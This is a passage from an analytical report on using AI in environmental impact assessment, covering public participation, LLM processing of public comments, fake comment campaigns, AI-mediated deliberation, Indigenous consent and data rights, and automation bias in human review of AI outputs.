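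There is still little direct evidence that this works. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a Dutch prototype that uses RAG to compare public evidence of industrial emissions with the conditions in companies' permits. The researchers tried it on data from March 2025, including air-quality measurements, weather records and residents' complaints. They consider it feasible, but they did not contact the environmental service that enforces the permits, so its officials have not checked the results. The prototype also deals with plants that are already running. Checking a prediction about an unbuilt wind farm is harder because there are no emissions to measure.

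An authority could run a small test of such a tool before relying on it. Its staff could insert the kinds of errors they worry about into ten old reports, then count how many the software finds and how many false alarms it raises. The errors should include omissions as well as wrong numbers. Software that compares a report with itself can find two bird counts that disagree, but it can't detect that the surveyors never visited the moor at dawn unless the report gives the times of their visits. To check this, the authority needs the field records, and sometimes has to send its own ecologist to the moor.

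The same technology will help developers write longer reports more quickly. If the authority has no comparable tool, its one ecologist will have even less time for each page. Duflo and colleagues' experiment suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on software, in which the authority chooses the consultants and pays them from a fund that developers contribute to. AI could make the consultants' work easier to check, but without this change they would still have to please the developers who pay them.

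## Public participation and local and Indigenous knowledge

A planning authority could use an LLM to sort ten thousand comments on the wind farm in an afternoon. It could also use the LLM to predict what people who never commented would have written, much as researchers simulate survey respondents. The gains and losses from these uses depend on the purpose of participation.

### Three purposes of participation

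People who take part supply information. A farmer who has grazed sheep on the moor for forty years knows which ditches run dry in August, information that no dataset records. People can also influence how the authority frames the question. The company wants to know which arrangement of thirty turbines kills the fewest curlews, while the villagers may ask why there should be thirty, or who will own them. People can also give or withhold consent. A landowner can refuse to let the company's lorries cross her field, and under international standards, governments should seek the consent of Indigenous peoples before approving projects on their land.

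| Purpose | Can AI do it? | How AI can help | How AI can do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Partly, if somebody has already recorded the information | It can transcribe, translate and search comments | It can drop a fact that only one person reported |
| Framing the question | It can suggest questions but not settle which one to answer | It can draft alternatives and show their effects | It can force comments into categories the authority chose in advance |
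| Giving or withholding consent | No | It can explain the project in people's own language | It can make predicted agreement look like agreement |

The choice of what to ask the public can settle part of a decision in advance. An authority that asks only where to put the turbines has already decided that there will be turbines. An LLM might well suggest a better question than anyone at the public meeting, but the people who have to live with the decision can reasonably object to leaving that choice to software.

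### Participation that avoids the conflict

People invited to take part may still not discuss what divides them. *Participatory ecosystem services research in the face of disputed values* (Barnaud, De Longueville and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 articles published between 2007 and 2019, about half of them on European cases. It used ten multiple-choice questions to record what each study's researchers had discussed with participants.

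In 37 per cent of the articles, participants could change the list of services under study. Only 2 per cent let them discuss the idea of an "ecosystem service" and choose a different term, as the villagers might want to do for the chapel walk. Open discussion of disagreement was also uncommon.

| Subject | Articles that did not mention it | Articles in which participants discussed it together |
|---|---|---|
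| Differences in values between groups | 48% | 11% |
| Trade-offs between services | 31% | 22% |
| Differences between scientific and local knowledge | 80% | 13% |
| Unpredictability of the ecosystem | 63% | 13% |

In the remaining articles, the researchers mentioned or analysed trade-offs but did not discuss them with participants. Many studies therefore asked people what they valued without having them discuss it with others who wanted something else. The studies that did discuss trade-offs often used simulations and games, and were more likely to discuss how unpredictable the ecosystem was. Barnaud and colleagues suggest that people who argue about a real decision can't avoid the gaps in the evidence.

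The review's evidence on power is less direct because it recorded what researchers reported, not who dominated the meetings. Barnaud and colleagues acknowledge that some discussions may have happened later or never reached a journal. But they cite earlier work that found knowledge about ecosystem services had little influence where it challenged established interests. They trace the problem to an assumption that people fail to cooperate because they misunderstand each other. On the moor, the company and the villagers may understand each other and still want different things. Barnaud and colleagues therefore recommend treating participation as negotiation and paying explicit attention to who has power.

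Langemeyer, Benra and colleagues write in *Ecosystem Services Justice* that people with more land, money and education have more influence over policies and plans for ecosystem services. A landowner who expects rent from the turbines can pay a lawyer to comment on the assessment, while a tenant farmer has to write his own comments after work.

AI could make this imbalance worse without anyone intending it. A chatbot can interview 500 residents separately at little cost, so an authority might choose that over a difficult meeting. The authority would then have a good record of individual opinions but would not know what the residents would accept after hearing each other.

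### Processing comments step by step

When an authority receives hundreds of letters, staff usually split each one into separate points, classify the points by subject, group similar ones and draft replies. A letter that mentions both the curlews and the access road, for example, has to reach an ecologist and a transport planner.

PNNL, the US laboratory whose drafting work is described above, built software called CommentNEPA for most of this work. In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) explain that ordinary code controls the order of the steps and uses an LLM only for narrow tasks. The LLM first summarises each letter, then lists the letter's concerns with supporting quotations. The program checks that each quotation closely matches text in the letter. Next, the LLM follows the agency's written guidance to assign each concern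 to one or more categories. Finally, it summarises each category with references to the original letters. The program stores every instruction and result, so staff can trace a sentence in the final summary back to the letter it came from.

The program also tries out different instructions for the LLM. It gives each set of instructions i an average loss Lᵢ, which measures how poor its results have been, and chooses that set with probability

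exp(−β × Lᵢ) / Σ exp(−β × Lⱼ)

The sum covers all the options, and β controls how strongly the program favours instructions that have worked well. One option is always to write new instructions, which the program treats as having the average loss of those it has already tried. Suppose it has tried two sets, with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and β is 5. The program then has a 67 per cent chance of reusing the better set, a 9 per cent chance of reusing the worse one, and a 24 per cent chance of writing a new set.

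The losses come mostly from a separate LLM task that criticises the results. Staff rate a few results, and the program penalises the critic by the squared difference between its rating and theirs. In theory, a few human ratings can improve thousands of automatic ones this way. Raab and colleagues tested the software without any staff ratings, so their results show how it performs before people correct it.

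They ran it on 1,616 letters from four federal reviews and compared the results with the work agency staff had done at the time. For quotations, recall is the share of staff's chosen sentences that the software also quoted, and precision is the share of the software's quoted sentences that staff had also chosen. The figures for categories compare the subjects that staff and the software identified in each letter.

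| Review | Letters | Categories | Quotation recall | Quotation precision | Category recall | Category precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel plant | 49 | 19 | 47.0% | 90.7% | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| Nuclear power plant | 82 | 39 | 30.1% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 26 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 48.9% | 49.8% |
| Solar energy on public land | 1,198 | 62 | 23.5% | 72.7% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
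| All four | 1,616 | | 23.1% | 73.7% | 49.9% | 38.1% |

The quotation recall of 23 per cent understates the software's performance. Raab and colleagues warn that the passages marked by staff and those quoted by the software are not directly comparable. In one letter about the solar plan, staff had marked a whole passage as a comment on the choice of plan. The software quoted four sentences from it and put them in the same category. The rest of the passage counted as missed, although the software had identified the writer's main point. Staff also vary in how they mark letters, with some marking long passages and others splitting them into small pieces.

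The category results are more worrying. For a typical letter, the software missed about half of the subjects that staff had found. Raab and colleagues regard 50 per cent recall as good when there are up to 62 categories, many easily confused, and it is far better than chance. But if the software files a point about the village spring under "soils", the hydrologist may never see it. Quotation recall also fell as letters got longer. Long letters often set out detailed evidence, so the software may perform worst on the letters that most need careful reading. Raab and colleagues leave open whether critical information gets lost.

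In the first step, the LLM's summary of each letter is designed to leave out tone and authorship, so that an angry letter does not get more attention than a polite one with the same content. But the writer's identity can be part of the evidence. "The spring failed in 1995" is stronger evidence from the woman who carried water that summer than from someone who has never visited the moor. Tone may also be the only sign that a villager regards the chapel walk as a duty rather than a hobby.

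CommentNEPA does not draft replies to public comments. An LLM could draft a reply telling a resident which page of the report covers noise, and a staff member could check it in a minute. But a reply that promises or refuses to move a turbine commits the authority. An LLM with only the company's report to work from will probably defend the report, even where the resident has found a mistake.

### Nine hundred identical letters and one new fact

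Suppose the authority receives 901 letters about the moor. A bird charity has provided a 200-word text asking the authority to refuse the wind farm, and 900 people send it unchanged. A farmer sends the same text but adds 20 words: "When my father blocked the north ditch in 1976, the spring stopped within a week. Your road crosses that ditch."

His addition could change the project, because the company's consultants assumed that the spring's water comes from the south, and the planned access road crosses the northern edge of the moor. The farmer might be wrong, since 1976 was a very dry year and the spring could have failed anyway. But a hydrologist can test his claim by putting dye in the ditch and checking whether it reaches the spring.

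Software can lose this fact in several ways. Programs that look for duplicates often treat two letters as the same if they share enough text. The farmer's letter shares 200 of its 220 words (91 per cent) with the standard one, so a program with a cut-off of 90 per cent would discard it as another copy. If the program keeps the letter, a summary that lists only subjects raised in at least 1 per cent of letters will still leave out the spring, which appears in 0.1 per cent.

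Grouping can also misstate how strongly people feel. If the authority counts the identical letters as one comment, it ignores the fact that 900 people took the trouble to write. If it reports that 99.9 per cent of letters are mainly about birds, readers may take this for the public's view, although the letters came from people a bird charity had contacted. Signing a prepared letter takes a minute, so 900 signatures show that many people object but reveal little about how much each person cares.

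The authority can avoid these mistakes by producing two documents. One gives the number of letters, how many are identical and where they came from. The other lists every distinct factual claim, however few people made it. Staff can find these claims without an LLM by using a simple program to remove the standard text from each letter and then reading what remains, which here would be 20 words.

A frequency count is an even poorer guide to whose interests deserve protection. *No Walkovers*, an article on human rights assessments from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), argues that AI should not decide whose concerns matter most and warns against leaving out vulnerable groups because their views look statistically insignificant. On the moor, the villagers who drink from the spring will write only a small share of the letters if a national charity is campaigning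 about the birds.

### Comments sent in other people's names

Identical letters are easy to recognise, but an LLM can write 20,000 different letters for very little money, and a program that looks for duplicates would find none.

Even in the best-documented case so far, it is hard to establish what happened. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for much of Southern California voted on two rules that would have added fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that opponents sent more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform. The authority normally receives a handful of comments on an item. Its board rejected the rules seven to five, according to Planning Magazine.

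The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the email sent in their name. Five replies are far too few to estimate the share of false emails, because even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that the three might have forgotten, and that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although customers now use the tool for others. It remains unproven that AI wrote the emails. People inside the agency believed the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the agency's spokeswoman could not comment on that.

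New Mexico's attorney general made a more thorough check in 2026, analysing all 17,419 public comments on an air quality permit for a data centre that would serve Oracle and OpenAI (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*). About 60 per cent contained the same letter in favour of the project. Another 4,700 or so, most of them against it, came from 17 internet addresses. One computer had sent 22 comments in the names of public officials and organisations, and several of those officials said they had neither written nor authorised them. The attorney general did not identify who was responsible or say that AI was involved. He concluded that a number of the comments could not be used to measure public opinion until somebody had verified them.

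In both cases the harm came from false names, which people can also use without AI. Authorities would therefore do better to verify senders' identities than to guess whether software wrote the text. A resident may have good reasons to get help from an LLM, for example if she writes poorly in the official language, and software that claims to detect AI text could penalise people like her. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-generated.

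Checking senders' identities can discourage people from commenting. A villager who works for the landowner, for example, may not dare to comment if the authority publishes her name. To reduce this risk, the authority can confirm her identity privately and publish only the comment. It should also judge any factual claim on its merits. If someone using a false name writes about the north ditch, the hydrologist should still test the ditch.

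### AI as a mediator

People can respond to each other in a citizens' assembly or a village meeting, which written comments don't allow, but good facilitators are scarce and large groups are hard to manage. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for such discussions, called the Habermas Machine, and published their results in *Science* in 2024.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One LLM drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The system picks a statement with broad support, the members criticise it, and the LLM revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiment in April and May 2023. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred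 the AI's statement to a human mediator's in more than 56 per cent of cases. This advantage is clear but modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professional facilitators.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up, adds that the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. The follow-up emphasizes the machine's skill less than its potential to make deliberation quicker and open to more people.

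Ordinary LLMs did worse at representing minorities in later tests. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The models consistently under-represented minority views, and their summaries varied with the order of the opinions. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the Habermas Machine includes a model trained to predict each member's reaction, and members can object before the statement is final. An LLM that only summarises public comments gets no such correction, so an authority that simply pastes comments into a chatbot should expect minority views to be under-represented.

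The authority can't rely on another LLM to find the problem either. When the researchers compared LLMs' ratings of summaries with people's ratings, the correlation never exceeded 0.4. A smaller model that they trained on human ratings reached about 0.48, still far too low for it to reliably replace people. The authority could instead show a draft summary to some of the people who commented, including those with unusual views, and ask whether it represents them.

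Some critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's 2025 argument that software designed to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Suppose seven residents would accept a smaller wind farm and three reject any turbine in sight of the chapel. All ten might endorse a statement that "development should respect local heritage". A council that received only this statement would not learn that residents disagree about turbines near the chapel, which is the point it has to decide. Barnaud and colleagues found the same avoidance of conflict, and AI could now produce it faster. An AI mediator would be more useful if it also recorded the strongest remaining disagreement in words that each side accepted.

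AI mediation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If those people stay away, even a fair summary of the meeting will leave out their views. The people who do come still have to read, write and return for later rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this effort as the main limit on AI mediation and proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. These may be useful for exploring compromises, but it is unclear whether people would be bound by what their representatives accept.

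### Why only the people themselves can consent

Consent matters most where a people has a right to be asked for it. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments are to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. "Free" means nobody threatens, bribes or rushes them. "Prior" means they decide before approval, while they can still refuse. "Informed" means they understand the project and its risks, in a language they use.

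Many governments interpret this as a duty to seek agreement in good faith, not as a veto, while many Indigenous organisations insist that consent means nothing without the right to refuse. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but other law can protect similar interests. In 2021, when all 151 turbines of two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula were already standing, Norway's Supreme Court ruled the farms' licences invalid because the turbines violated the right of Sami reindeer herders to practise their culture.

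AI can help people give informed consent by translating documents and answering questions about them. It could also make consent harder to obtain. If approvals took only weeks, as OpenAI hopes, a people whose assembly meets twice a year would have no time to decide.

Consent is something people do that changes what others are allowed to do to them. Even an accurate prediction that they would consent does not have this effect. If a company simulates a herding community and correctly predicts that 95 per cent of the herders would agree to the turbines, it still does not have their permission. Similarly, I may not take my neighbour's car without asking, even if I correctly predict that she would lend it to me. A summary also cannot replace the meeting where people gave their consent, although it can report that they did.

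Asking people also lets them negotiate. The herders might agree only if the company removes six turbines, pays for winter feed and stops work during calving. They might refuse at first to get a better offer. A company that acts on a prediction of their answer skips this negotiation and keeps what it might have conceded.

The prediction may not even be accurate. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* warns that simulated people can give a biased or flattened picture of marginalised groups. It adds that researchers often can't tell when a group differs enough from the training data for this to be a serious problem.

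People often consent through representatives. A lawyer can sign a contract for her client, and an elected council can agree to a project for its members. These arrangements work because the people represented chose the representative, set limits on what it may accept and can dismiss it. In principle, a community could give software a limited role of this kind. The software's authority would then come from the community's decision, not from how closely it imitated the community's members. A simulation that the company or the government built on its own initiative has no such authority.

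### Who controls the knowledge

Communities also need a say in what happens to the knowledge they share. Suppose herders mark calving grounds and sacred sites on a map so that a wind company can keep its turbines away from them. If the map enters a public database, tourists or looters could use it to find the sites, and another company could use it to plan a mine.

*Can AI support locally-led nature restoration?* (International Institute for Environment and Development, 2026) warns that Indigenous peoples may lose control over knowledge they contribute to AI systems, and that drones and sensors could track communities without their consent. Control over knowledge is hard to regain once a developer has trained a model on it. If a community withdraws a document, the operator can delete it from a searchable collection, but the only reliable way to remove what a model learned from it is to retrain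 the model without it.

Scientists usually want data to be easy to find and reuse, and platforms such as ARIES depend on this. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to complement that aim. Under these principles, the herders would decide who may use the map and for what purpose. A written agreement could allow its use for this one assessment, forbid training AI models on it and require the company to return or destroy its copies.

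The herders could also keep the map to themselves and tell the company only which areas to avoid. This protects the sites, but the company and the authority cannot check the claim, and a council may be reluctant to give up twenty turbines for reasons it can't examine. An independent expert whom both sides trust could use the map to confirm that the areas are justified, without making the map public.

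Even when people control their knowledge, others may not take it seriously. Barnaud and colleagues found that researchers mostly use local knowledge to fill gaps in scientific data, and they cite work showing that science usually prevails when the two conflict. An LLM trained mainly on scientific reports may reproduce this pattern. Neither kind of knowledge deserves automatic priority. The dye test can show whether the farmer's memory of the north ditch or the consultants' groundwater model is right.

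### When ordinary consultation fails

Comparing AI with well-run public consultation may seem unfair, because such consultation hardly exists. Public meetings often take place on a weekday evening in one language, a few confident people do most of the talking, and officials may have made up their minds beforehand. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein used the word "tokenism" for participation in which people can speak but can't ensure that anyone acts on what they say. A mother who can't attend the meeting loses nothing if a chatbot replaces it, and she may gain a chance to be heard.

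This objection is strong where the obstacle to participation is time or language. A villager who would never read a 2,000-page report could ask an LLM whether the report mentions her street. IIED describes a similar tool for farmers in Viet Nam, who could send questions in their own language by text, voice or picture. Such help is cheap enough to offer for every project, as human interpreters never were. But it does not reach everyone, because many community organisations lack laptops, smartphones or a reliable internet connection.

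The tools also make serious mistakes. If an LLM does not link "discharge point 4" to the village spring, a villager who asks about her water supply may get the answer that it is not affected. Machine translation tends to be weakest for languages with little written text, which include many Indigenous languages. A one-word error, such as translating "the road may not drain the peat" as "the road will not drain the peat", could make consent uninformed. The authority should therefore pay a fluent speaker chosen by the community to check the summary, and hold at least one meeting where people can question someone who is accountable for the answers.

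Translation helps much less if the consultation is captured or tokenistic. *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* describes planning projects in which residents used AI tools to compare development plans and reported more confidence in the decisions. But people can feel confident and well informed about a decision they had no chance to change. An authority could show that comments had an effect by publishing what it changed in response, what it refused to change, and why. A plain summary of the access road's effects is most useful to the villagers while the company can still move the road.

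## Automation bias and the limits of human review

Nearly every use of AI described so far ends with a person checking the result. An ecologist reads the drafted chapter, a planner looks over the sorted comments, and an official confirms the screening decision. These are forms of human oversight, in which a person can check, correct or reject an AI system's output. Whether a check protects anyone depends on how many mistakes the person notices and how often she wrongly changes something that was correct.

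### Why people accept what software produces

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, while studying how pilots use automated aids. The standard account is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. It linked automation bias to older research on complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seems to be working, and traced both largely to attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

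A planning officer with two weeks to read the wind farm report probably has other applications to review too. Checking a table of peat depths takes time away from them, so she stops making the checks that seldom find anything. That is sensible up to a point, which helps explain why the habit is so hard to break.

A run of correct outputs strengthens automation bias. Suppose an officer checks 100 figures in a report against their sources and finds them all correct. A system that gets 3 per cent of its figures wrong would pass this check about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the report contains 2,000 figures, about 60 could still be wrong.

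Time pressure may grow as the tools improve. Some of the specialists Bond and Dusík surveyed feared that clients would demand faster work, and expected AI to disrupt fees based on day rates. If a client pays for two days instead of ten because software writes the first draft, the consultant has less time to notice that a number looks odd.

It is also easier for the officer to defend agreeing with the software than disagreeing with it. If she accepts its finding that a chapter is complete, nobody asks her why. If she rejects it, she has to write a memo, delay the application and answer the company's lawyer. She can also partly blame the software if she wrongly accepts its finding, but not if she wrongly rejects it. Researchers have studied this motive less than they have studied attention.

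People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The officer can compare a bird count with the appendix in a minute, but she would need weeks and a hydrologist to test a groundwater model. She is therefore likely to defer most on the model, where a mistake could leave the village without water.

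### Wrong advice and missing advice

An LLM's chapter on water might state that the village spring gets its water from the south when it comes from the north, or it might leave the spring out. An officer who acts on the false statement makes what psychologists call an error of commission. If she overlooks the missing spring because nothing on the page drew her attention to it, she makes an error of omission. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate wrong advice with automation bias in the narrow sense and missing advice with complacency.

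In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often people miss events when an automated aid fails to alert them. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with an aid that usually alerted them to events and some without one. When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it responded correctly to 59 per cent of events. Students with no aid responded correctly to 97 per cent, although both groups could see the same gauges.

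An officer can check a statement by tracing it to its source, but this won't reveal that the spring is missing. To notice the omission, she needs her own list of what the chapter should cover, drawn from the scoping document, a site visit or the people who live there. Even this may not help if the omission happened before the chapter was written. *Adding fuel to the misinformed flames?* (Othman and Spence, 2026) argues that AI models influence which environmental conditions an organisation sees before any manager starts to interpret them. The essay offers no measurements, but the same problem can arise with habitat maps. If a map omits a small wetland, an officer can confirm that a chapter matches the map and still approve a road through the wetland.

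### What happens when professionals get wrong advice

Some of the clearest figures come from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image appeared with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

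| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The figures therefore show how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, but not how often a real tool would mislead them.

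*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar problem with an LLM. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

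If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped the other physicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that measured their accuracy without AI as a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability of more than 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold.

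### Experiments that found no bias, or the opposite one

The best-known experiment on public officials found no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction to help them make a decision about teachers' contracts. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those who received the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who received the expert's.

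In an earlier round with 904 other participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not do this. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made officials more careful. The experiment compared two sources of advice, so it can't rule out that officials trusted both too much.

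*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, also found no sign of uncritical copying. It compared notes by physicians whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by physicians whose patients had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have handled a bad recommendation.

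People can also reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even when they had seen it do better than a human. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, so access to the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Studies have therefore found both too much trust and too little among radiologists, which suggests that the task and the display matter at least as much as the reviewer's temperament.

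Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment measuring how environmental assessors respond to correct and incorrect AI output. da Conceição, in *What Artificial Intelligence Cannot Replace in Ecology?*, warns that ecologists could become passive validators of AI output, but bases this on an analysis of 11,749 publications. The share of those publications concerned with statistical inference and uncertainty fell over the past decade, though this may be only because other topics grew faster.

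It is hard to say whether assessors would do better or worse than doctors. An assessor has weeks rather than minutes, and can ask a colleague or visit the site. But a radiologist often learns later whether a patient had cancer, while an assessor seldom learns whether a prediction about curlews was correct.

### When a review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can do harm as well as good, and a short formula shows when. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after her review is

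e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

The final error rate includes both the errors a reviewer misses and the errors she adds. Suppose an LLM copies 1,000 figures from survey reports and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If the reviewer catches 30 per cent of the 50 errors, 35 remain. If she also overturns 1 per cent of the 950 correct figures, she adds between nine and ten errors, and the final error rate is 4.45 per cent. If she overturns 2 per cent, she adds 19 errors and the rate rises to 5.4 per cent, which is higher than it would be without review. A catch rate of 30 per cent is not unusually low, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave the correct rating in only 20 to 46 per cent of cases when the suggestion was wrong.

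The review helps only if the result is below e. Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives

d / w > (1 − e) / e

| AI error rate e | How many times likelier she must be to overturn an error than a correct output | Highest tolerable w if d is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |

Review is therefore most useful when the AI performs poorly. The draft impact statements described earlier contained enough mistakes that an expert's review would almost certainly improve them. As the software gets better, the reviewer has to be more accurate to add anything.

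A reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. An ecologist who finds an error on every page of a draft will read the next page carefully, but she may skim if she finds one in every hundred pages.

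The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. If leaving an AI error in place is nine times as harmful as overturning a correct figure, the 50 original errors count as 450. After the review with w at 2 per cent, the 35 missed errors count as 315 and the 19 new ones as 19, for a total of 334. The review is then worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. The formula also excludes anything the AI failed to mention, so a reviewer with excellent values of d and w could still approve a chapter that omits the spring.

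### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. The policies assume that people can recognise bad outputs, but Green concludes from the evidence that they mostly cannot. An oversight rule can then do more harm than no rule, because an agency can answer objections to a flawed system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the system fails, that official takes the blame, while the people who built or bought it escape scrutiny.

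Suppose a planning authority uses software to grade reports on peat, and villagers complain that the software overlooks drainage. The authority replies that an officer reviews every grade. If she catches three mistakes in ten, the reply is true, but her review gives the villagers little protection. Warning her about automation bias, as the European Union's AI Act in effect requires, also helps little if instructions do not prevent the bias.

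Defenders of oversight reply that a badly designed review is no argument against review in general, because an authority can measure what its reviewers catch, change how they work and measure again. Green accepts much of this. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and that the public should be able to examine this case before adoption. The remaining disagreement is about systems whose oversight nobody has tested. Green would not let agencies use them, whereas many existing policies require only that somebody be in charge of checking.

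Green's rule makes sense for a screening tool, because a wrong exemption can end the inquiry before anyone else sees the project. The rule would be too strict for a first draft of a noise chapter that two acousticians will rewrite.

An authority can measure d and w only where somebody knows the right answer, as with a bird count or a legal threshold. If software grades the loss of the chapel walk as "minor" and an officer changes it to "major", she has neither caught an error nor made one, because the grade depends on what people value. Her review is the decision itself, and the software's grade can only influence it. A high catch rate on bird counts is therefore no reason to trust the arrangement on questions like this.

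### How well the remedies work

A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar methods with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, although people disliked the most effective ones most. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. No group saw the chatbot's answer first, so the result doesn't show that answering first helped.

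Reviewers can list the effects they expect before they read an AI's draft. The evidence for this remedy is good but comes mostly from studies of laypeople doing short tasks. It is also one of the few remedies that can catch omissions. If an officer lists the effects she expects a project to have on a moor, including any on a spring there, she will notice if the draft leaves the spring out. The list may take her an hour, and she does not need to repeat the whole assessment.

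Planting errors is one of the best ways for an authority to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, and it can test software the same way. If reviewers find 12 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is about 30 per cent, though the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. Airports do something similar when they add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Its value as a cure is less certain. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people detect rare targets afterwards. But the practice worked by making them more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from other objects. A reviewer who changes this way will catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs, so the authority has to measure w as well. It must also remove every planted error before it publishes the report.

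In a blind second assessment, another person does the work without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Many breast-screening programmes in Europe already have two radiologists read each mammogram. The method is expensive, but it can reveal omissions and give an estimate of how many remain. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. Suppose one assessor lists 20 effects of the wind farm and another lists 15, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. Together they have found 23, so they have probably missed about two. If both tend to overlook the same things, as two ecologists might overlook an effect on a ceremony, the true number is higher. The second assessor should therefore have a different background and should not use the same LLM.

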